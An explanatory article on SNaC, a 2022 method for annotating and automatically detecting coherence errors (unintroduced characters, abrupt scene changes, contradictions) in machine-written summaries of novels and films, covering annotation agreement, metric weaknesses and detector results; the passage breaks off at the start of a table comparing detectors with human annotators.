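# SNaC, a method for finding coherence errors in summaries of long stories

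## Why long summaries needed a separate test of coherence

SNaC, short for Summary Narrative Coherence, is a method for finding the places where a machine-written summary of a book or film stops making sense to its reader. It consists of a list of error types, a procedure for marking them by hand, a collection of marked summaries, and a set of detectors, which are models trained on those summaries to find errors automatically. Goyal, Li and Durrett, of the University of Texas at Austin, described all four in *SNaC* (2022), published that December at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Later methods, such as BooookScore, use a large language model to mark the errors.

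A machine summary of Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* shows how a long summary can be incoherent. In one passage, Miss Manette gets a letter from the bank about her father's small property. In the next sentence, she wants to go to France to identify her father and "restore him to life". A Mr. Lorry then explains that her father is in a house in Paris under another name. The story then moves to a courtroom, where a Mr. Darnay is on trial for treason.

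Goyal and colleagues point to four faults in these few sentences. The reader isn't told who Mr. Lorry or Mr. Darnay is. The wish to restore the father to life is unexplained, so the reader can't tell whether he is ill. And the scene moves to the courtroom before Miss Manette's journey is resolved. A human-written summary avoids most of these faults with only a few more words, explaining that five years have passed, the year is 1780, Charles Darnay is a young Frenchman, and Lucie Manette and her father are reluctant witnesses against him.

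### Coherence and factual consistency

None of the four faults is a factual error. In the novel, Mr. Lorry does tell Miss Manette that she is going to Paris to restore her father to life, because he has spent eighteen years in prison. The same passage also contains a factual error that someone who has only the summary cannot notice. It has Darnay's "patriot friend, Roger Cly" testify against him, but in Dickens the patriotic friend is John Barsad, and Cly is Darnay's servant.

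A text is coherent if its parts connect, do not contradict each other and stay relevant, so that a reader can follow it. A summary is factually consistent, or faithful, if it agrees with its source. Coherence can be judged from the summary alone, without the check against the source that factual consistency requires, and a contradiction counts against coherence only if the summary contradicts itself. This makes a large practical difference for summaries of novels, because someone judging coherence does not need to read the novel.

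A summary can also be readable but wrong. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) built the model behind the Dickens summary, and their paper, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, gives an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. A man asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model, which saw only the surrounding passage, wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage.

News summaries also get different ratings for coherence and factual consistency. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three experts scored the output of 16 summarizers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including these two. BanditSum, a system that copies whole sentences from the article, averaged 4.99 for consistency but 3.28 for coherence. Copying makes false statements unlikely, but the copied sentences may not fit together. A version of the language model GPT-2 that had not been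 trained to summarize scored slightly higher on coherence (3.63) than on consistency (3.40).

Goyal and Durrett, who later co-developed SNaC, had already studied factual errors in summaries. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), they sorted the errors of news summarizers into those about named entities, events and other noun phrases, and separated garbled facts from invented ones. They then studied what training examples a detector of factual errors needs. These can be artificial errors, which a program can make by swapping a name or a number in a correct summary, or real machine summaries in which people have highlighted the false words.

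On XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, detectors trained on artificial errors scored between 50.9% and 54.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on just 2,000 human-marked examples did much better. One that learned only whether each summary contained an error reached 65.6%, and one that also learned the error's location reached 78.7%. Part of that gain came from the second detector's different model design, which reached 70.9% without the locations, but the locations clearly helped.

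SNaC applies the same approach to coherence by having people mark the exact words at fault and label the type of error. It also uses summaries long enough to test whether one sentence follows from another, which is impossible with XSum's single-sentence summaries.

### Summaries built in pieces

The book summaries in SNaC come from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 in two sizes, with 175 billion and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). GPT-3 takes 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, but the books in the training set averaged over 100,000 words, so Wu and colleagues had a program cut each book into chunks. The model summarizes each chunk, the program joins consecutive summaries (typically 10 to 13 at the lowest level), and the model summarizes the joined text. The joining and summarizing repeat until one summary covers the whole book. Each round of summarizing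 shortens the text by a factor of five to ten.

Wu and colleagues worked on book summaries mainly to study how to train models with human feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. A summary of a novel is hard to evaluate because checking it directly means reading the novel. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) likewise presents the project as a test of alignment techniques, in which people judge a summary with the help of the model's own summaries of smaller parts of the book.

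However, summarizing a book in pieces can leave gaps. Suppose an early chapter introduces Mr. Lorry at length, but its summary leaves him out. Later chapters assume readers have met him and use only his name, and summaries of those chapters will tend to do the same. To reduce this problem, Wu and colleagues gave the model as many of its earlier summaries as would fit alongside each new passage, but this can only help with details those summaries kept. Training did little to correct the problem either, because the reward for each summary depended on that summary alone. A summary that left out Mr. Lorry was not penalized if he appeared in a later one. Wu and colleagues admit that the results "lack coherence" and often read like a list of events.

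Goyal and colleagues took their book summaries from one level below the top of this process. Each is a series of short summaries, about 35 sentences in total, which the model never rewrote as a whole. They cover the book more fully than the final summary would, but probably have more noticeable breaks between their parts.

For films they used a system that Zhang, Ni and colleagues describe in *Summ^N* (2021). It runs on BART, a smaller language model with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Summ^N also cuts the source into segments, summarizes each and joins the results. It repeats this until the text is short enough for a last model to write the final summary. BART's input is only the current segment, without earlier summaries as context.

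The training examples may make the summaries even less coherent. In one of Zhang and colleagues' two methods for preparing them, a program pairs each segment with the sentences of the human-written summary that share the most words with it. The model then learns to produce sentences that have been taken out of their original context.

Summ^N was trained on transcripts of television episodes, but Goyal and colleagues ran it on film scripts because episodes often refer back to earlier ones, so a summary of one could confuse a reader even if the summarizer worked well. The film summaries are about 40 sentences long.

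### The automatic scores

Researchers on long summaries have mostly relied on ROUGE, a family of measures that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004). These measures count what a machine summary shares with one or more summaries that people wrote. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

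A weakness of such counting is that "consumers prefer imported cars" gets little credit for matching "people like foreign cars". Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replace the exact match with a degree of similarity. The language model BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token's neighbours as well as on the token itself. Each of the $n$ tokens of the human-written text, with vector $h_i$, then pairs up with the most similar token of the machine text, with vector $m_j$. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, and the score is the average over all pairs:

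$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \cos(h_i, m_j)$$

Repeating the calculation from the machine text to the human text gives a second average, and the usual BERTScore combines the two.

To test whether these measures reflect how well a reader can follow the text, Goyal and colleagues corrupted the 175-billion-parameter model's summaries in three ways. They shuffled all the sentences, repeated a random half of them, or kept only the names and added frequent word pairs such as "of the" and "that he". For an upper bound, they scored another human-written summary of the same book.

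| Summary | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine summary, intact | .51 | 41.9 | 11.0 | 17.1 |
| Sentences shuffled | .51 | 41.9 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Half the sentences repeated | .49 | 44.7 | 10.6 | 17.2 |
| Names and frequent word pairs only | .26 | 42.8 | 10.1 | 16.3 |
| Summary by a person | .53 | 45.8 | 12.5 | 17.9 |

Shuffling leaves ROUGE-1 at 41.9 because the words are the same, and BERTScore stays at .51. Repeating half the sentences raises ROUGE-1 to 44.7, probably because a longer text has more words to match. This increase closes more than two thirds of the gap to the human-written summary. Even the collection of names and word pairs scores higher than the intact summary on ROUGE-1, though its BERTScore is much lower.

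Goyal and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that shuffling and repetition hurt neither ROUGE nor BERTScore. Shuffling lowers ROUGE-L by 1.5 points, about twice the gap between the intact machine summary and the human one, and repetition lowers BERTScore by .02. But ROUGE-L rises slightly under repetition, so it is not a test of coherence either, and a user with only ROUGE-1 and BERTScore could not tell a summary from a shuffled version of it.

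There is similar evidence from news summaries. Fabbri and colleagues compared each automatic measure's ranking of summarizers with experts' rankings, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. ROUGE-1 reached 0.53 for factual consistency but only 0.25 for coherence. ROUGE-3, which counts runs of three words, reached 0.71 for consistency and 0.22 for coherence. Most of the measures they tested did worst on coherence.

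### One score from a human reader

The obvious alternative is to ask people. In a holistic rating, a reader gives the whole text a single score, often on a scale of 1 to 5 (a Likert scale). Goyal and colleagues had three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, rate the coherence of 100 summaries in this way. All three had experience of marking up text for language research. Such ratings are of little use unless different readers give similar ones, and the usual measure of that is Krippendorff's alpha:

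$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Suppose two readers, A and B, each mark the faulty sentences in a ten-sentence summary. A marks six. B marks four, three of which A also marked. They disagree about four sentences (three that only A marked and one that only B marked), so $D_o$ is 0.4. Together they made 20 decisions, ten "faulty" and ten "fine". Two decisions drawn at random from this pool differ with probability 10/19, so $D_e$ is about 0.526 and alpha is 0.24. Alpha is low because the readers agree on six sentences out of ten, when they would be expected to agree on nearly five by chance. With ratings from 1 to 5, alpha can also take the size of a disagreement into account, so that a 1 against a 5 counts for more than a 3 against a 4.

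Precision, recall and F1 apply instead when one set of marks is treated as correct. If A's six marks are exactly the real errors, then three of B's four marks are real errors, a precision of 0.75, and B has found three of the six real errors, a recall of 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2 \times 0.75 \times 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6$. It is closer to the lower number, so marking only the one sure case gives a low F1, and so does marking every sentence, unless nearly every sentence is faulty.

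The three workers' agreement on the 100 summaries was low, with an alpha of 0.19. Goyal and colleagues compare this with 0.48 for crowdworkers who rated news summaries under a similar procedure. They think the gap shows how hard it is for raters to agree on a single score for a text of more than 500 words.

That seems right, but the comparison is loose. The news summaries were about three sentences long, and different people rated them. They also came from 16 models, while the book summaries came from two sizes of one model. If the texts in a set are similar in quality, $D_e$ shrinks and alpha falls, even when the raters' scores are always close. This may explain some of the gap.

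The news figure was also poor. Fabbri and colleagues considered the agreement among their crowdworkers unacceptably low, and found almost no correlation between the crowd's scores and those of their experts. Agreement among the experts started at 0.41 and reached 0.71 only after a second round, in which they reviewed the scores they disagreed about.

Even if annotators agreed more closely on a single score, readers could not tell from a 2 out of 5 where the summary goes wrong or how to fix it. SNaC's annotators instead read two to four sentences at a time, mark the words that confuse them and choose the type of error from a list, which includes characters without an introduction (CharE), references to unknown events or objects (RefE), abrupt changes of scene (SceneE) and contradictions (InconE).

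## The error types and how annotators marked them

SNaC's list of coherence errors draws on a linguistic theory that Tanya Reinhart proposed in 1980. It holds that a coherent text must meet three conditions: connectedness (which she called cohesion), consistency and relevance. Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023) illustrate each condition in *A Novel Computational Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment*. Two sentences are connected if the second refers to something in the first, as in "Dan is nice. Even Su likes him", or if a relation such as cause or contrast links them. A text is consistent if all its sentences can be true in the same world, so a text that says a dead father decided to smoke a pipe is inconsistent. A sentence is relevant if it bears on the topic of the whole text. In a story about a chemical burn, the remark that the professor is a great musician is irrelevant.

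In SNaC, a character without an introduction (CharE) breaks connectedness, because nothing ties the new name to what the reader already knows. A contradiction (InconE) breaks consistency, and an abrupt change of scene (SceneE) involves both connectedness and relevance. Goyal and colleagues do not match a reference to an unknown event or object (RefE) with any condition. Connectedness seems the best fit, since the text refers back to something the summary never mentioned.

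Linguists disagree about how much connectedness matters to coherence. Giora (1985), in *Notes towards a Theory of Text Coherence*, argues that sentences can be linked and still make no sense together, as in "Mira lives near Rona. Rona has a moustache." She also quotes a newspaper passage about writers and their imagined cities that reads well without any such links. For Giora, a text is coherent if all of it is about one topic. SNaC's error types don't depend on settling this dispute, because they also reflect errors that real summarizers made. But if Giora is right, checking each sentence against its neighbour is not enough, and SNaC's annotators judge each passage against everything before it.

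### The seven types

Goyal and colleagues explain the error types with a summary of a novel about a painter, John Fenwick. In the part given as context, Fenwick borrows money from a Mr. Morrison to move to London, where he becomes infatuated with Madame de Pastourelles, a beautiful and intelligent artist. In the next segment, Fenwick impresses Lord Findon in Paris and writes to Mrs. Morrison about her husband's suicide. A tramp threatens to kill Fenwick's wife and child. Fenwick then has lunch with Madame de Pastourelles, "a beautiful artist", and Eugenie, a wealthy benefactor. The segment also contains the sentence "She promises to help him help customers."

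| Type | What annotators mark | In the Fenwick summary |
|---|---|---|
| CharE | A new person who appears without any background or relation to other characters | Lord Findon |
| RefE | An event or object that is new, but worded as if the reader knew of it | "her husband's suicide" |
| SceneE | A sudden shift in the setting or story | The tramp's threat |
| InconE | A contradiction of something else in the summary | "In Paris", just after the move to London |
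| RepE | Repeated content | The second "beautiful artist" |
| GramE | Ungrammatical or nonsensical text | "help him help customers" |
| CorefE | A pronoun that could refer to several people or things | "She", which could be either woman |

The contradiction is debatable, since Fenwick could have travelled to Paris. Eugenie is also new, but the summary introduces her as "a wealthy benefactor", so she is not a CharE. Famous people such as Barack Obama need no introduction. CharE covers only people because the summaries so often failed to introduce them, while stories set in the real world have less need to explain their places and organizations. SceneE also applies when a scene breaks off after wording that led readers to expect more. Annotators mark whole sentences for SceneE.

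SNaC's coherence errors are CharE, RefE, SceneE and InconE. The other three types are language errors, which annotators use to mark faults that they might otherwise record as coherence errors. Unclear pronouns count as language errors, even though a pronoun is the kind of link that connectedness requires. Goyal and colleagues classified them this way because an unclear pronoun rarely stopped readers from following the story unless the text was also ungrammatical. GramE, another language error, includes obvious violations of common sense, some of which would break Reinhart's consistency condition. SNaC's coherence category is therefore somewhat narrower than Reinhart's theory would make it.

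Annotators never see the book or the film script, so they cannot notice that the Dickens summary gives Darnay's "patriot friend" the wrong name. Finding such errors is not part of their task in SNaC.

### The marking procedure

An annotator works through a summary in order, one segment at a time. The book summaries already have breaks, which give segments of 2.7 sentences on average. The film summaries have none, so Goyal and colleagues split them into groups of three sentences. When judging segment $S_i$, the annotator can see that segment and the context $S_0, \ldots, S_{i-1}$.

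Each error becomes a triple $(S_i, t_j, e_j)$, where $S_i$ is the segment, $t_j$ is the span of words at fault and $e_j$ is the error type. In the Lord Findon example, $t_j$ is the words "Lord Findon" and $e_j$ is CharE. For contradictions and repetitions, the annotator also marks the earlier words that the new ones contradict or repeat. When the annotator has nothing left to mark in a segment, the next one appears.

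The annotators worked in FALTE, a web tool that Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) built for marking errors in long texts. Other researchers can use it with their own error types and segment lengths. When an annotator moves the cursor over a name, the tool highlights the name's other mentions, which makes it easy to check whether a character has appeared before. Annotators can also return to earlier segments and add or delete marks, so the final marks may differ from their first impressions.

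The three experts were the paper's own authors. They marked ten book summaries, five from each size of GPT-3, and made 724 marks. Next, they recruited Mechanical Turk workers who had experience with similar tasks and paid each one $12 to mark two of the same summaries. The authors compared the workers' marks with their own and sent each worker individual feedback. They also gave the workers a fully marked summary to learn from, mainly because workers and experts often disagreed about RefE and SceneE.

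The workers who passed then marked 150 other summaries, 55 from each size of GPT-3 and 40 of films. Three workers marked each summary. Goyal and colleagues report 11 workers in the SNaC paper but 12 in the FALTE paper, without explaining the difference.

The full dataset has about 9,600 marked spans, in summaries totaling about 6,600 sentences. The paper's abstract and the data page by Goyal and colleagues both give the number of summaries as 150, but the 9,600 spans include the experts' marks, so they come from 160 summaries. Crowdworkers marked about 8,800 of the spans.

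### Agreement between annotators

To measure agreement, Goyal and colleagues first reduced the marks to whether each sentence or segment contained any coherence error. Krippendorff's alpha for the crowdworkers was .59 by sentence and .69 by segment. The experts reached .77 and .90, but high agreement was to be expected because they had designed the scheme. The crowdworkers agreed much less on language errors, with alphas of .22 and .28.

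The crowd's agreement of .69 is higher than the .49 that Goyal and colleagues calculated for crowdworkers' ratings of news summaries, which are about as long as a SNaC segment. They turned those 1-to-5 ratings into yes-or-no labels at the cutoff that gave the best agreement, so the comparison if anything favours the news ratings. But two annotators can both answer "yes" to whether a segment is faulty for different reasons, as when one marks only Lord Findon and the other marks only the suicide.

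A stricter measure compares the marked tokens for each type of error:

| Type | Experts' alpha | Crowd's alpha | Tokens marked by one crowdworker or more that a second also marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharE | .91 | .69 | 67% |
| SceneE | .57 | .30 | 35% |
| InconE | .18 | .13 | 14% |
| RefE | .25 | .10 | 11% |

Annotators sometimes disagree only about where a span begins and ends. When Goyal and colleagues extended overlapping marks to cover the same words, alpha among crowd annotators rose to .22 for RefE and .21 for InconE. Both values are still low, and unclear boundaries cannot explain the alpha of .30 for SceneE, because annotators mark whole sentences for that error.

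The larger problem is that readers differ in how much explanation they need. A summary of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd* says that Gabriel's reputation as a shepherd makes it hard for him to find work, and that Bathsheba decides to manage "the farm". Only one annotator asked why his reputation would be a drawback, and only one noticed that the summary hadn't mentioned the farm before. Both marks fit the definition of RefE.

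Other studies that asked people to mark exact spans also found low agreement. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same summaries, and the F1 between them was 0.34 even when any overlap counted as a match. It fell to 0.20 when the error type also had to match. For translation errors, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an overlap F1 of at most 0.51 between human annotators.

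### Why the authors pooled the marks

Goyal and colleagues could have kept only the errors that at least two annotators marked. They kept all of them, because in their judgment each annotator had high precision but low recall: the marked errors were mostly real, but each person missed many that the others found. (CharE was the exception, with high recall too.)

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had seen the same pattern in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, where crowdworkers marked errors in short passages of news text, so they assigned ten people to each passage. One person's marks for incoherence, compared with those of the other nine, had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of only 0.15.

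Pooling is a reasonable choice for collecting examples of errors, and a stricter rule would have removed most of the RefE marks. It does mean that the number of recorded errors depends on the number of annotators. Suppose a summary has 40 real errors, and each annotator has a 40% chance of finding any one of them. Suppose each annotator also marks two harmless passages that nobody else marks. With $n$ annotators, the expected number of recorded errors is

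$$N(n) = 40\,(1 - 0.6^n) + 2n$$

One annotator would record 18 errors, three would record about 37, and ten would record about 60, a third of them false. Real errors vary in how easy they are to spot, so actual counts would grow at different rates, but they would still rise with more annotators.

This affects the figure of about 30 coherence errors per summary, which Goyal and colleagues give as evidence that the summarizers do not produce coherent narratives. The dataset has 60 marks per summary, or 20 per annotator. The figure of 30 presumably counts each error once and leaves out language errors. It would have been lower with one annotator and probably higher with ten. Goyal and colleagues also warn against comparing total error counts, but their reason is that the severity of an error depends on the reader and the purpose of the summary.

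### Which errors were common

Most of the coherence errors are CharE, SceneE or RefE, and CharE is the most frequent. The smaller models, GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and BART, made a larger share of language errors than the 175-billion-parameter model. Annotators also marked more of the text in the smaller GPT-3's summaries as faulty, mainly because of SceneE and GramE. The true gap in coherence may be wider, because workers tended to skip a coherence error such as RefE when the same words were also ungrammatical.

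These errors seem to be typical of summaries. Goyal and colleagues gave a later version of GPT-3 the opening sentences of three summaries and had it continue the stories. The continuations contained almost no CharE, RefE or SceneE, but a lot of repetition. Three stories are weak evidence, but the difference is plausible, because a summarizer can easily include a character and leave out the introduction, while a model inventing a story has no source to draw unexplained characters from.

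These counts are harder to interpret because the dataset contains no summaries written by people, and careful readers will find something to mark in almost any text. Dou and colleagues mixed human-written news passages with machine-written ones without telling annotators which were which, and the human passages got error marks too. GPT-3 with its best settings got about as few error marks as the human writers.

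Without annotations of human-written summaries for comparison, it is unclear how many of SNaC's 30 errors per summary a good human summary would also have received. The Dickens example leaves little doubt that the machine summaries are worse, but it does not show by how much. Goyal and colleagues also describe SceneE errors as a prominent difference between machine and human summaries, but this claim cannot be tested with their dataset.

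### Marked errors and overall ratings

Goyal and colleagues also wanted to know which errors influence a holistic rating. They correlated the number of errors an annotator marked in a summary with the same person's rating of that summary from 1 to 5, so the low agreement between raters (an alpha of 0.19) is not an obstacle. A correlation of −1 would mean that ratings fall in a straight line as the number of errors rises, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

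The correlation was −0.34 for language errors and −0.26 for coherence errors. For SceneE alone, it was −0.05. Goyal and colleagues conclude that people asked to rate coherence pay more attention to grammar than to coherence.

The numbers are too close to show that one correlation is stronger than the other. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) explain in *cocor* that such a claim needs a direct test of the difference. Goyal and colleagues do not report one, but a rough version is possible. They list −0.22 as statistically significant at the 5% level and −0.21 as not significant, which implies between about 75 and 92 ratings. Assuming 90 ratings and a correlation of 0.5 between the two error counts, a standard test of the difference between −0.34 and −0.26 gives a z-score of about 0.8, below the 1.96 needed for significance. Even if the two error counts correlated at 0.8, the z-score would be only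 about 1.2.

RefE, a coherence error, has the strongest correlation of any single type at −0.29, compared with −0.25 for GramE, so the results by type do not favour grammar either. SceneE could matter as much as grammar, because its estimate is based on 90 ratings and has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.16.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) offers some support for the idea that readers concentrate on the surface of a text. Its evaluators mostly cited grammar, spelling and style, but they were judging whether a person or a machine had written the text, not whether it was coherent.

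A safer conclusion is that the ratings have little to do with marked errors of any kind. The total number of errors correlates with the ratings at −0.33, so it accounts for only about 11% of their variation.

### Similar methods on other texts

SNaC's comparison between marking and holistic rating also varies the text length and the rating scale, among other things. Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023), in *COHESENTIA*, ran a more controlled test by having the same 500 GPT-3 stories rated in two ways. In the holistic version, raters scored each story's coherence from 0 to 100. In the incremental version, they judged one sentence at a time, chose reasons based on Reinhart's conditions for any sentence that seemed incoherent, and then scored the whole story. Alpha for the final score was .66 in the holistic version and .86 in the incremental one.

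This is good evidence that working through a text in steps makes people agree more, even on a single overall score. Raters may have agreed more partly because they based the score on the problems they had just recorded, since the number of problems correlated with the score at −0.89. The holistic result is also far better than SNaC's 0.19. Maimon and Tsarfaty used stories averaging only 6.5 sentences, corrected the grammar beforehand, and trained the raters in both methods. Some of the disagreement in SNaC's holistic ratings therefore probably came from the long texts and the lack of training.

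Goyal and colleagues tested their error types only on stories, and left open whether they would work for material such as government reports. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Locality in Abstractive Text Summarization*, adapted the types to such reports. They dropped CharE and changed SceneE to TopicE, an abrupt change of topic. They kept RefE, InconE and RepE, and counted repetition as a coherence error. A typical RefE was an abbreviation the summary had not yet spelled out, and one InconE was a mention of seven states followed by a list of nine.

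Liu and colleagues used these types to compare their own system, PageSum, which processes a document in separate pages, with an existing one called LED. Three of the authors marked 30 summaries from each system without knowing which system had produced each one. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.57.

| Errors in 30 summaries | LED | PageSum |
|---|---|---|
| RefE | 41.7 | 32.3 |
| TopicE | 19 | 14 |
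| InconE | 8.3 | 10 |
| RepE | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| Total | 78.7 | 64.7 |

Averaged over the three annotators, LED's summaries have 2.6 errors each and PageSum's have 2.2. Adding annotators would not push these averages up as it does pooled counts. Each SNaC annotator made about 20 marks per summary, but comparing that figure with these would not be a fair comparison of the summarizers, because the texts, annotators and lists of errors all differ. Liu and colleagues do not test whether PageSum's lead is larger than chance would produce. Their study does show that the scheme can work outside fiction with only small changes.

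Work on audio description, the spoken account of a film's images for blind viewers, has since used similar categories. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) includes among its error types a "contextual gap", where information missing from the preceding description confuses the listener. Unlike SNaC's annotators, the people marking these errors also see the film clip, so they can check the description against its source.

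## Models trained to detect the errors

Marking long summaries by hand is expensive, so Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to do it. A detector receives a sentence $s$ and its context $c$, all the summary text before $s$. In the simpler version of the task, it predicts only whether $s$ contains a coherence error. In the harder version, it also predicts the type and span of each error. Like the annotators, it isn't given the book or film script.

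Goyal and colleagues used about 4,200 annotated sentences for training, 230 for development (choosing settings such as thresholds) and 1,800 for testing. The total is close to the number of sentences that crowdworkers annotated, so they apparently didn't use the ten summaries that experts annotated. They counted a sentence as faulty if any of its three annotators marked a coherence error in it.

### Scores that need no marked errors

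The simplest method uses GPT-2, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, where $w_k$ is its $k$-th word:

$$P(s \mid c) = \prod_{k} P(w_k \mid c, w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1})$$

The method reports an error if the result is below a threshold, which Goyal and colleagues chose using the development sentences. A sentence that doesn't follow from its context should be improbable. But rare words also make a sentence improbable, and a new name is hard to predict whether or not the text introduces it properly.

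The entity grid, which Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata proposed in 2005, looks at people and things instead of words. The textbook chapter *Discourse Coherence* explains the underlying idea: a coherent passage stays with a few entities, while an incoherent one might swing from John to Jenny to a piano store to a living room. The grid records whether each entity is the subject of a sentence (S), its object (O), in some other role (X) or absent. Goyal and colleagues estimated how often each role follows another from the human-written summaries in BookSum, a collection of book summaries. They then scored each sentence as follows:

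$$w(c,s) = \sum_{e \in E} \log p\big(r(s,e) \mid r(c^{-1},e)\big)$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the last sentence of the context, $E$ is the set of entities in either sentence, and $r(x,e)$ is the role of entity $e$ in sentence $x$. Again, a score below a threshold counts as an error.

Suppose the context ends with "Fenwick meets Lord Findon" and the next sentence is "Lord Findon buys a painting". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

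| Entity | Role in the first sentence | Role in the second | Probability of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenwick | Subject | Absent | 0.5 |
| Lord Findon | Object | Subject | 0.2 |
| Painting | Absent | Object | 0.1 |

The score is the natural logarithm of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about −4.6. If the second sentence were "A tramp threatens a child", both men would disappear (say, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7) and two new entities would enter (0.1 each). The score would fall to about −5.7, so a threshold of −5 would flag this sentence but not the original.

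The grid can therefore detect some abrupt scene changes. But it compares each sentence only with the one before it, and it can't detect whether the text has explained who Lord Findon is. Each entity also adds a negative number to the sum, so a sentence that mentions many people scores badly even if it is clear.

### Artificial errors

Most earlier work on coherence trained models on errors that a program had inserted into good text. Goyal and colleagues tried two versions of this approach, both using BookSum summaries that do not overlap with the test set.

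The first imitates CharE and RefE. A program works out which words refer to the same person or thing. It then deletes the sentence that first mentions an entity from the context, and presents the sentence with the second mention as the one to judge. In the human-written Dickens summary, for example, it could delete the sentence that introduces Charles Darnay as a young Frenchman, so that his name next appears without explanation. The same sentence with its full context serves as a coherent example.

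The second version imitates SceneE. The program replaces the next sentence of a summary with a random one from later in the same summary. The original next sentence is the coherent example.

Goyal and colleagues used 6,000 training examples of the first kind and 3,800 of the second, half of them coherent. They trained a separate detector on each set, using T5-Large, a language model that takes in text and produces text. On new artificial examples, the detectors were right 77% and 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the labels are wrong because deleting a sentence does not always make a text incoherent. For example, a character's second mention may explain well enough who they are.

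### Training on SNaC's marks

Goyal and colleagues also trained T5-Large on the SNaC annotations. One version predicts only whether there is an error. The other also predicts the type and span of each error, except that it gives no span for SceneE, which always covers the whole sentence. Both accept at most 1,024 tokens of input, enough for most of these summaries.

The code that Goyal and colleagues released takes a table with one row per sentence, so a summary of 40 sentences needs 40 rows. A row for the Fenwick summary could look like this, with the context shortened:

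| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| id | 1 |
| context | John Fenwick borrows money from Mr. Morrison and moves to London to paint. |
| sentence | In Paris, he impresses Lord Findon with his work. |
| Correct output | false [character: Lord Findon] [inconsistent: In Paris] |

The brackets are only for readability. "False" means the sentence is not coherent, and the output for a sentence without errors is just "true". The labels for RefE and SceneE are "event" and "scene".

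### How well the detectors did

The entity grid did worst on the test sentences. GPT-2's probabilities did better, but worse than any of the trained detectors. Goyal and colleagues conclude that language models cannot detect coherence errors by adding up word probabilities. This holds for GPT-2, but one small model is too little evidence for a conclusion about language models in general.

To compare the trained detectors, Goyal and colleagues set each one's threshold so that 70% of the sentences it flagged were faulty (a precision of 0.7). They then measured recall, the share of faulty sentences that it found:

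| Training data | CharE | SceneE | RefE | InconE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted first mentions | .61 | .47 | .48 | .15 | .43 |
| Replaced next sentences | .31 | .35 | .32 | .09 | .27 |
| SNaC, yes or no only | .89 | .84 | .64 | .51 | .73 |
| SNaC, with types and spans | .90 | .82 | .58 | .47 | .70 |

A precision of 0.7 is less demanding than it sounds. The summaries average about 41 sentences and 30 coherence errors. If the errors fell at random, about half the sentences would contain at least one, so a detector that flagged every sentence would have a precision of about 0.5. Still, the SNaC-trained detectors find far more errors than the others at that precision.

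The figures for single types are upper limits. Flagging a sentence for any reason counts as finding every error in it, so a detector that detects only the unknown Lord Findon also gets credit for the contradiction about Paris. Even for changes of scene (SceneE), the detector trained on deleted mentions found more errors than the one trained on replaced next sentences (.47 against .35).

Goyal and colleagues conclude that a strong detector needs human annotations. The amount of data does not explain the gap, since one of the artificial sets was larger than SNaC's training set. But the SNaC-trained detectors also had the advantage of being trained on output from the same three summarizers that produced the test sentences, while the others were trained on altered human writing. Testing on a summarizer whose output was not in any detector's training data would have helped to separate the two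 explanations, but Goyal and colleagues do not report such a test.

Learning to give types and spans did not improve the yes-or-no answers (.70 against .73). This differs from Goyal and Durrett's earlier work on factual errors, where learning the locations helped. But only the version with spans can tell a user what to fix. Goyal and colleagues also scored it on naming the right types of error in each sentence:

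| Type | Precision | Recall | F1 | Predicted spans that overlap a marked one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharE | .86 | .74 | .80 | 99% |
| SceneE | .58 | .49 | .53 | 100% |
| RefE | .45 | .25 | .32 | 87% |
| InconE | .25 | .01 | .02 | 0% |

The detector detects CharE errors well. These are the most common coherence errors and the ones annotators agree on most. It finds about half of the SceneE errors and a quarter of the RefE errors. Some of its apparent false alarms may be real errors that all three annotators missed. The last column is a lenient measure, since one shared word counts as an overlap. It is not meaningful for SceneE, because the detector predicts no span for those errors.

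The previous table overstates how well the detector finds contradictions (InconE). Its recall is .47 there and .01 here, so nearly all of the contradictions it was credited with finding were in sentences that it flagged for another reason. Goyal and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of training examples. Contradictions are probably also harder to detect, because they can involve any earlier sentence, while an unexplained name is often visible in the sentence itself.

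### Comparison with human annotators

Three annotators marked each test sentence, so Goyal and colleagues could compare the detector with a human annotator. They pooled the marks of two randomly chosen annotators into an answer key and scored the third annotator and the detector against it. The figures in brackets are the detector's precision against the pooled marks of all three.

| Type | Detector: precision | Recall | F1 | Person: precision | Recall | F1 |
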